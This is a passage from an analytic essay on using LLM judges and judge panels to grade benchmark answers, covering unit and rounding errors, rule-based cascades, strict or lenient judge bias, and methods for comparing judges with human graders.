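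The table also shows which way the judges erred. Let $A$ be the number of correct answers that a judge accepts and $E$ its total number of errors. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2A}{2A + E}$$

GPT-4.1 was mostly too strict on numerical answers. It made 156 errors on the 434 answers and had an F1 of 0.316, which means that it accepted only 36 correct ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B made 147 errors and had an F1 of 0.664, so it accepted 145 correct ones. Since the test contains at least 145 correct answers, GPT-4.1 rejected at least 109 correct answers and accepted at most 47 wrong ones. By contrast, Liu and colleagues suspect that judges are generally too lenient, because most of the disputed answers in their full collection turned out to be wrong.

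Some of the error patterns that they compiled from human annotators' explanations concern numbers directly:

- An answer in another unit is correct if it agrees with the reference after conversion.
- An answer with the opposite sign is correct if the question asks for a decrease and only one of the two texts writes it as a negative number.
- An answer with more decimal places than the reference is incorrect if it rounds to a different value.
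- A very large number written as a power is incorrect if it does not equal the reference when worked out.

By these rules, "679 N cm" is correct and "6.797 N m" is incorrect. But VerifierBench leaves out numerical answers whose acceptable margin is unclear, so it does not test how judges handle an answer like "6.8 N m".

Newer judges do much better on VerifierBench as a whole. Zhao and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy for GPT-5.4 Mini, about the same as the largest CompassVerifier and roughly 10 points above GPT-4.1, but they do not report accuracy on numerical answers separately. Running calculations also seems to help. On a set of scientific answers, a 4-billion-parameter verifier with access to tools scored 89.7%, while a related verifier eight times its size without tools scored 86.4%.

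The most important errors in a calculation are near misses, such as "6.97 N m" with two digits swapped. Xin's off-by-one test covered only rule-based grading, and none of these studies reports how often language-model judges accept near misses.

### Rules first, judges second

A rule-based checker can replace exact match as the first stage of the cascade described earlier, in which a judge sees only the answers that the first stage rejects.

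StudyBench checks answers with rules first, then sends those the rules reject to an LLM judge. On 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the rules accepted 739. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, accepted another 1,753 of the remaining 5,981, which raised the model's measured accuracy from 11.0% to 37.1%. If the judge's verdicts are all right, the rules alone had a recall of 29.65%. Most of the recovered answers were equations, intervals, numbers, lists of several values and short phrases.

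That recall figure is uncertain because it is reported without a human check of the judge's verdicts. If the judge accepted 5% of the wrong answers it saw, about 220 of the 1,753 recoveries would be mistakes, and the score would be about 3 points too high. The judge is also more lenient about estimates than a strict equality check, so some recoveries may reflect that difference in rules rather than an error by the checker.

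Huang and colleagues compared a cascade of rules followed by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each part alone. Average recall over the four mathematics datasets was 0.929 for the rules, 0.926 for the model and 0.958 for the cascade. On the hardest dataset, precision fell from 0.988 with the rules to 0.971 with the cascade. Some judges in the study were easy to fool, and one accepted a lone "{" where the reference was 0.3. Few benchmark answers are deliberate attacks, but a cascade sends the judge all the garbled answers that the rules could not read.

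A panel can take the judge's place in the second stage. Let $t_r$ and $f_r$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the rules accept, and let $t'$ and $f'$ be the shares that the panel accepts among the answers the rules reject. The cascade then accepts

$$t = t_r + (1 - t_r)\,t', \qquad f = f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f'$$

Suppose that a panel accepts 95% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones, while the rules accept 60% and 0.5%. If the panel is just as accurate on the answers that the rules reject, the cascade accepts 98% of correct answers. But those answers are probably harder. If they include every correct answer that the panel gets wrong, $t'$ is only 35/40 = 0.875, and the cascade accepts 95%, the same as the panel. In both cases, it accepts between 4% and 4.5% of wrong answers. The cascade may therefore be no more accurate than the panel, but it needs fewer verdicts. For a model that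 is right 70% of the time, five judges would give about 2,900 verdicts per 1,000 answers instead of 5,000.

A cascade of this kind offers no protection against "6.79 kN m". The rules reject it, the panel sees it next, and a majority might overlook the "k". Zhao and colleagues avoid this by letting their code return three verdicts: correct, incorrect or abstain. The judge sees only the answers on which the code abstains. For a question like the torque one, the code looks for a single final number and checks that the question supplies any missing unit. It abstains if it does not support the unit, if there are several final numbers or if it cannot parse the expression. An evaluator could extend this to the five answers as follows:

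| Answer | What the code does |
|---|---|
| 6.79 | Accepts, because the question fixed the unit |
| 679 N cm | Converts and accepts |
| 5.01 lbf ft | Converts and applies the tolerance, or abstains if it does not support the unit |
| 6.8 N m | Applies the tolerance |
| 6.79 kN m | Converts and rejects |

A language model wrote the code for AutoVerifier from recurring errors in 5,000 examples, and Zhao and colleagues kept a rule only if it caused no new errors when they re-ran those examples. Across four benchmarks, the code settled 2,665 of 8,295 answers (32%) and matched the benchmark's label every time. It corrected 149 mistakes that GPT-5.4 Mini would have made, and average accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.1%. Rules for numbers and units accounted for 369 of the settled answers and 22 of the corrections. A simpler control with a few generic checks, such as exact numerical equality, settled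 502 answers but got 18 of them wrong, which slightly lowered accuracy.

None of these studies tested majority voting on unit-converted answers. In theory, a vote should correct occasional slips in arithmetic, as long as the judges make them independently. But a program can do the conversion without error and with very little compute. A vote is even less suited to rounding. SciEGQA's instructions, for example, set no limit on rounding, so a three-to-two vote on "6.8 N m" may only show how many judges prefer a loose tolerance. Stating the tolerance in the prompt would remove that source of disagreement.

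The test would need no human graders. A program could convert reference answers into other units to make correct answers, then change a digit or a unit prefix to make wrong ones. Running each judge and the panel on both sets would show how many conversion errors voting removes and how many slightly wrong answers the panel accepts.

Better rules and judges would still leave some disagreements with the labels. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 answers on which AutoVerifier's judge and the benchmark's label differed. They attributed 27 of the disagreements to the judge and 53 to ambiguity or annotation problems.

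## Where judges and human graders part

Researchers find out which answers a judge and a person grade differently by reading the disputed verdicts, or at least by counting the errors in each direction. An agreement rate such as 88% does not show this.

### A hand audit of older judges

Badshah and Sajjad also audited the errors of individual judges when they tested CLEV. The judges were all from 2024 or earlier, and each had graded 7,500 answers. Taking the majority verdict of three people as the truth, they randomly drew 50 false acceptances and 50 false rejections for each judge. They describe four patterns in these errors.

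**Invented justifications.** One question asked which German foreign minister signed the Treaty of Versailles. The reference was "Hermann Müller" and the answer named him, but Mistral 7B rejected it on the grounds that Müller was the chancellor and Gustav Stresemann had signed as foreign minister. The treaty was signed in 1919, but Müller became chancellor in 1920 and Stresemann became foreign minister in 1923. When Mistral 7B answered the same question itself, it named a third man, Matthias Erzberger, which was inconsistent with the reason it gave for its verdict.

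GPT-3.5 and Mixtral 8x7B often rejected answers that were worded differently from the reference or were more or less specific. To give an invented example, a judge might reject "April 1912" because the reference is "1912". The published acceptance rates are consistent with this. Excluding FreshQA, the study has 20 pairings of a dataset and a tested model. Mixtral accepted fewer answers than human graders did in all 20, by 5.7 points on average, and GPT-3.5 accepted 3.4 points fewer.

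Judges sometimes overrated detailed, fluent answers and underrated short correct ones. For instance, a judge might accept a wrong name because a paragraph of accurate background surrounds it.

**Outdated knowledge.** A FreshQA question asked when the Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins. The reference answer was November 24, 2024, but the judge accepted January 1, 2023, and wrote that the date matched "the information provided". Badshah and Sajjad treat this as a problem with recent events, but the judge may have failed to compare the two dates, since a judge's explanation is weak evidence of what caused its verdict.

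The audit included equal numbers of both errors and did not count the patterns, so it cannot show how common each pattern is. Averaged over the tested models, each of the five judges accepted fewer FreshQA answers than people did, and Llama 3.1 70B accepted 12.3 points fewer. These totals suggest the opposite of Badshah and Sajjad's conclusion that judges tend to accept wrong answers to time-sensitive questions.

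Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels. People accepted 81.7% of Mistral 7B's answers on FreshQA but only 46.0% on Natural Questions, although many FreshQA questions concern events the model could not have known about. If the FreshQA labels are too generous, some of the judges' apparent false rejections were correct. The doubt about these labels is another reason for caution about CLEV's very high scores on FreshQA.

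Newer judges probably override references less often, as GPT-5 did in the swapped-reference test described earlier. Many recent disagreements also come from ambiguity or faulty labels, as the AutoVerifier paper reports.

### Strict and lenient judges

*Beyond Case Law* provides a clear example of a strict judge. Its questions concern South Korean fire-safety rules, and its reference answers are official replies from the country's fire agency. GPT-4o graded answers it had written itself. It rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted only 3.2% of the wrong ones, so any preference for its own answers was not enough to make it lenient.

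The paper says that the judge falsely rejected some accurate answers because they were less specific than the reference, and penalised others because they were more specific than a short official reply. Both explanations can be true if the judge treated the reference's level of detail as part of the standard, as GPT-3.5 and Mixtral did in the older audit. The prompt may have encouraged this by requiring an answer to be "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer". The false acceptances included generic answers that left out a necessary body, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

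*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite bias on a benchmark of written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The Brazilian model Sabiá-4 splits each official answer into criteria and judges whether a response meets each one. Two reviewers checked 200 of these yes-or-no verdicts, and the judge's most common error was marking a criterion as met when the reviewers did not.

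The published agreement figures do not fit this easily. If two graders mark shares $x$ and $y$ of the criteria as met, the earlier formula for chance agreement can be rewritten as

$$2p_e - 1 = (2x-1)(2y-1)$$

Percent agreement and kappa together give $p_e$ for each pair of graders. The three pairs give three equations in three unknown shares, and the equations have two solutions.

| Share of criteria marked as met | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Judge |
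|---|---|---|---|
| If the judge was lenient | 16% | 21% | 26% |
| If the judge was strict | 84% | 79% | 74% |

The judge is lenient, as reported, only in the top row. In that row, people found only about a fifth of the criteria met, which would make the sample unusually hard, since the tested models scored between 4.18 and 9.10 out of 10 on the full benchmark. In the bottom row, which looks more like the rest of the benchmark, the judge is stricter than both reviewers. Either the sample was unusual or the paper has the direction reversed, so BLUEX v2 is weak evidence that judges are lenient.

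Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025) found in *Climate Finance Bench* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also a strict judge when grading answers to questions about companies' sustainability reports. It rejected 54 answers that people had marked correct and accepted 18 that people had marked incomplete or incorrect.

Mankour and colleagues consider their judge's strictness desirable because false acceptances would inflate scores, while Santos and colleagues consider their judge's leniency preferable in a benchmark meant for ranking models. Neither argument is convincing, because either bias makes the scores inaccurate, and a ranking can be wrong whenever the judge is stricter with one model than with another.

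The choice of judge affects the direction even when the prompt and the answers stay the same. On Natural Questions, Badshah and Sajjad's judges differed from people's acceptance rate by the following amounts, averaged over five tested models:

| Judge | Difference from people |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | −5.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.4 points |
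| Mistral 7B | +3.4 points |

DeepSeek-V3, the newest of the five, came closest, but one dataset is not enough to show that stronger judges are less biased. The table gives a reason to check the direction of each judge's bias before combining judges into a panel. Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and Llama would probably make a strict panel, because any two of them can reject an answer.

### Partial answers and partial credit

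*Climate Finance Bench* shows where a judge and human graders disagree most, because both used three labels. One annotator labelled each of the 330 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded them.

| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: incomplete | Judge: incorrect | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (174) | 120 | 36 | 18 | 69% |
| Incomplete (63) | 14 | 24 | 25 | 38% |
| Incorrect (93) | 4 | 6 | 83 | 89% |

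The judge recognised most of the incorrect answers but agreed with the human graders on only 38% of the incomplete ones. It also called 36 correct answers incomplete, twice as many as it called incorrect. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether an answer was complete rather than whether it was true.

The reported agreement depends heavily on how the researchers treat the "incomplete" label. Mankour and colleagues report 83.9% agreement on a loose criterion, which merges "correct" and "incomplete", and 68.7% on a strict one, which requires an exact match among the three labels. The table also gives the figure for a benchmark that credits only complete answers. The judge and the annotator agreed on 258 of 330 answers (78.2%), both marking 120 correct and both withholding that label from 138.

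| Treatment of incomplete answers | Agreement | Kappa | Score from people | Score from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 83.9% | 0.64 | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| No credit | 78.2% | 0.57 | 52.7% | 41.8% |
| Half credit, with all three labels compared | 68.7% | 0.51 | 62.3% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls by 15 points from the top row to the bottom row, although no verdict has changed. The judge's score is 10 or 11 points too low in every row, so 83.9% agreement doesn't mean that its scores are any more accurate.

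A loose criterion can also hide the difference between a good judge and a poor one. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 84.4% on the loose criterion, slightly above Claude, but only 54.2% on the strict one.

When judges choose among three labels, the panel may not reach a majority. Five judges might vote two "correct", two "incomplete" and one "incorrect". Evaluators need a rule for such votes, and the median works because the labels have an order. In this example the median is "incomplete", the third of the five votes sorted from best to worst.

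### The human standard

People grade partial answers differently too, depending on their instructions. One example in BLUEX v2 asks what ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, does in muscle contraction. The official answer is that ATP provides the energy to separate the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. The table applies the standards from five studies to a hypothetical response that says ATP provides energy and names both proteins, but leaves out the separation of the cross-bridges.

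| Standard | Likely score |
|---|---|
| CLEV's guide for people: an answer that omits essential information is wrong | 0 |
| *Beyond Case Law*: the answer must be comprehensive relative to the reference | 0 |
| *Climate Finance Bench*: on the right track but missing key details | Incomplete |
| BLUEX v2: two of three criteria met | 0.67 |
| Warm-model study: correct if any part matches the reference | 1 |

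Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) chose the last standard, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, because the tested models wrote long, chatty answers. The two people who checked the judge used the same criteria, so their agreement with the judge shows that it applied the standard well, but not that the standard suits other benchmarks.

Two people will disagree on some answers even with the same instructions. Agreement between people is therefore a useful baseline for agreement between an LLM judge and a person.

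| Study | Items | Between two people | Between the judge and each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 235 | 95.7%, kappa 0.92 | 90.2% and 86.0%, kappa 0.81 and 0.73 |
| Santos and colleagues | 200 | 94.5%, kappa 0.82 | 89.5% and 87.0%, kappa 0.69 and 0.64 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Not stated | kappa 0.88 | 88.3%, kappa 0.74 |

(The last row compares the judge with a single set of human labels.) The judges fell short of the human yardstick in all three studies. One possible excuse is that the disputed answers were ambiguous, but the first two rows show that this explains little. Let $d_{12}$ be the number of items on which the two people disagree, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the numbers on which the judge disagrees with each of them. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge has to side with one person whenever the two disagree, so each of those items adds one to $d_1 + d_2$. An item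 on which the judge contradicts both people adds two. The number of such items is therefore

$$x = \frac{d_1 + d_2 - d_{12}}{2}$$

In BLUEX v2, the judge disagreed with one reviewer on 21 criteria and with the other on 26, and the reviewers disagreed with each other on 11. The judge therefore contradicted both reviewers on (21 + 26 − 11) / 2 = 18 of the 189 criteria on which they agreed. In the warm-model study, the corresponding counts are 23, 33 and 10, so the judge contradicted both people on 23 of the 225 answers on which they agreed. In both studies, when the two humans agreed, the judge contradicted them about one time in ten.

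How often human graders agree can depend on the model under test. Badshah and Sajjad's three graders all agreed on 98% to 99% of the TriviaQA answers from four models, but on only 90.0% of those from DeepSeek-V3. Fleiss' kappa was at least 0.935 for the four models and 0.456 for DeepSeek-V3. Badshah and Sajjad attribute the low value to the kappa paradox, but the share of disputed answers was also at least five times as high for DeepSeek-V3 as for the other models. Agreement measured on one model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on another's.

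### Tests for replacing a person

Two methods use comparisons with human graders to determine whether an LLM judge can replace a person. Both can also test a panel's majority verdict by treating it as a single judge's verdict.

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 models on 1,994 answers from six datasets. Three trained annotators scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference. The first step required a judge's scores to correlate with the average human score at 0.80 or higher, and 36 models passed. Correlation alone is not enough, because a judge that scores every answer 0.3 too low can still correlate very highly with the human scores.

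The second step therefore uses kappa. Let $\kappa_J$ be the judge's average kappa with the three people, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the people themselves. Then

$$z = \frac{\kappa_J - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The study calls a judge "human-like" if $z$ is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 54 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent, so half passed. The average kappa between people was 0.801, and the highest-ranked judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had 0.813. Newer models did not always match human scores more closely. GPT-5 Chat had a correlation of 0.809 with the human scores, compared with 0.880 for Llama 3 70B, which is more than a year older.

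The weak point is $\sigma$, which comes from only three kappas. If some pairs of people agree much more than others, $\sigma$ is large and a poor judge can pass. The published values also don't quite follow the formula. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.792, below the human average of 0.801, yet its $z$ is +0.41. According to the study, the human average varies with the judge in the group, but the printed formula uses only the kappas between people.

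The paper suggests that super-consistent judges may be either more reliable than people or too simplistic. If they are more reliable, they should agree with people more than people agree with each other. For example, if three people each misgrade 5% of the answers independently, with yes-or-no verdicts, any two of them agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 95%.

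The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, asks whether a judge matches a group of people about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three annotators and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each answer, check whether the judge or the omitted annotator agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
3. Compare how often each of them does at least as well as the other. The judge wins if its share is not lower by more than a chosen margin, after allowing for sampling error. The margin reflects how much cheaper the judge is than a person.
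4. Repeat this for every annotator. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 200 answers, the judge does better than the omitted annotator on 12, worse on 18 and equally well on 170. The judge does at least as well as the annotator on 182/200 = 91% of answers, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 188/200 = 94%. The judge is therefore 3 points behind, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, and it wins if the test allows a margin of 10 points. With the same percentages on only 50 answers, the standard error would be about 5.5 points and the result would be inconclusive.

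The choice of margin matters a great deal when people rarely disagree. BLUEX v2 has only two reviewers, too few for the full test, but its figures show why. Reviewer 1 agreed with Reviewer 2 on 94.5% of the criteria and the judge agreed with Reviewer 2 on 87.0%, a gap of 7.5 points with a standard error of about 2.2. The judge would lose to Reviewer 1 with a margin of 10 points but win with a margin of 15, even though it disagreed with Reviewer 2 more than twice as often as Reviewer 1 did. A margin of a few points would be more sensible for short answers with clear references.

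Neither test shows whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, or whether it treats all models alike.

### What a useful human check contains

At least two people should grade each answer separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the tested model. Badshah and Sajjad used three graduate students and hid the models' names. In the legal and warm-model studies, two of the authors did the grading, and people who worked on the same study may agree with each other more than outside graders would. *Climate Finance Bench* has only one label per answer, so we can't know how many of its 103 mismatched labels another person would also have disputed.

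The graders also need a written standard. The guide for CLEV is a good model because it settles the common problems in advance:

- Extra information is acceptable if it contains no errors.
- A partial answer that omits something essential is wrong.
- If there are several references, the answer has to match only one.
- Graders may look up facts and synonyms, but the reference remains the main basis for the verdict.

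The judge should receive the same rules as the human graders. Otherwise, a disagreement could mean either that the judge made a mistake or that it was following different instructions. Evaluators should also measure agreement on answers they didn't use to improve the prompt. Santos and colleagues revised their judge's prompt over several rounds by studying answers on which it disagreed with people. If any of those answers were among the final 200 items, the reported agreement is too high.

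Random sampling is simple, but it wastes effort when the judges are accurate, because most of the answers that people read will have correct verdicts. An evaluator can instead include more of the answers that are likely to be wrong, then weight the results, as Feng and colleagues did in their retest of string metrics and judges. Suppose a panel grades 1,000 answers, splits on 100 and is unanimous on 900. People grade all 100 split verdicts and a random 150 of the unanimous ones, so each of those 150 stands for six answers. If they find 30 errors in the first group and 3 in the second, the estimated error rate is

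$$\frac{30 + 6 \times 3}{1000} = 4.8\%$$

Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 33/250 = 13.2%. A simple random sample of 250 would contain only about 12 errors, so this design gives the evaluator nearly three times as many to learn from. The sample still has to include unanimous verdicts, because errors that every judge makes appear only there.

Evaluators should report the false rejection and false acceptance rates separately for each tested model and each kind of answer. Measuring a false rejection rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points requires people to grade about 140 correct answers from each model. SciEGQA's check included far fewer, and few evaluators could afford that much grading for every model on a long leaderboard. They can do this grading for the two or three models whose order matters most and report the rest as less certain.
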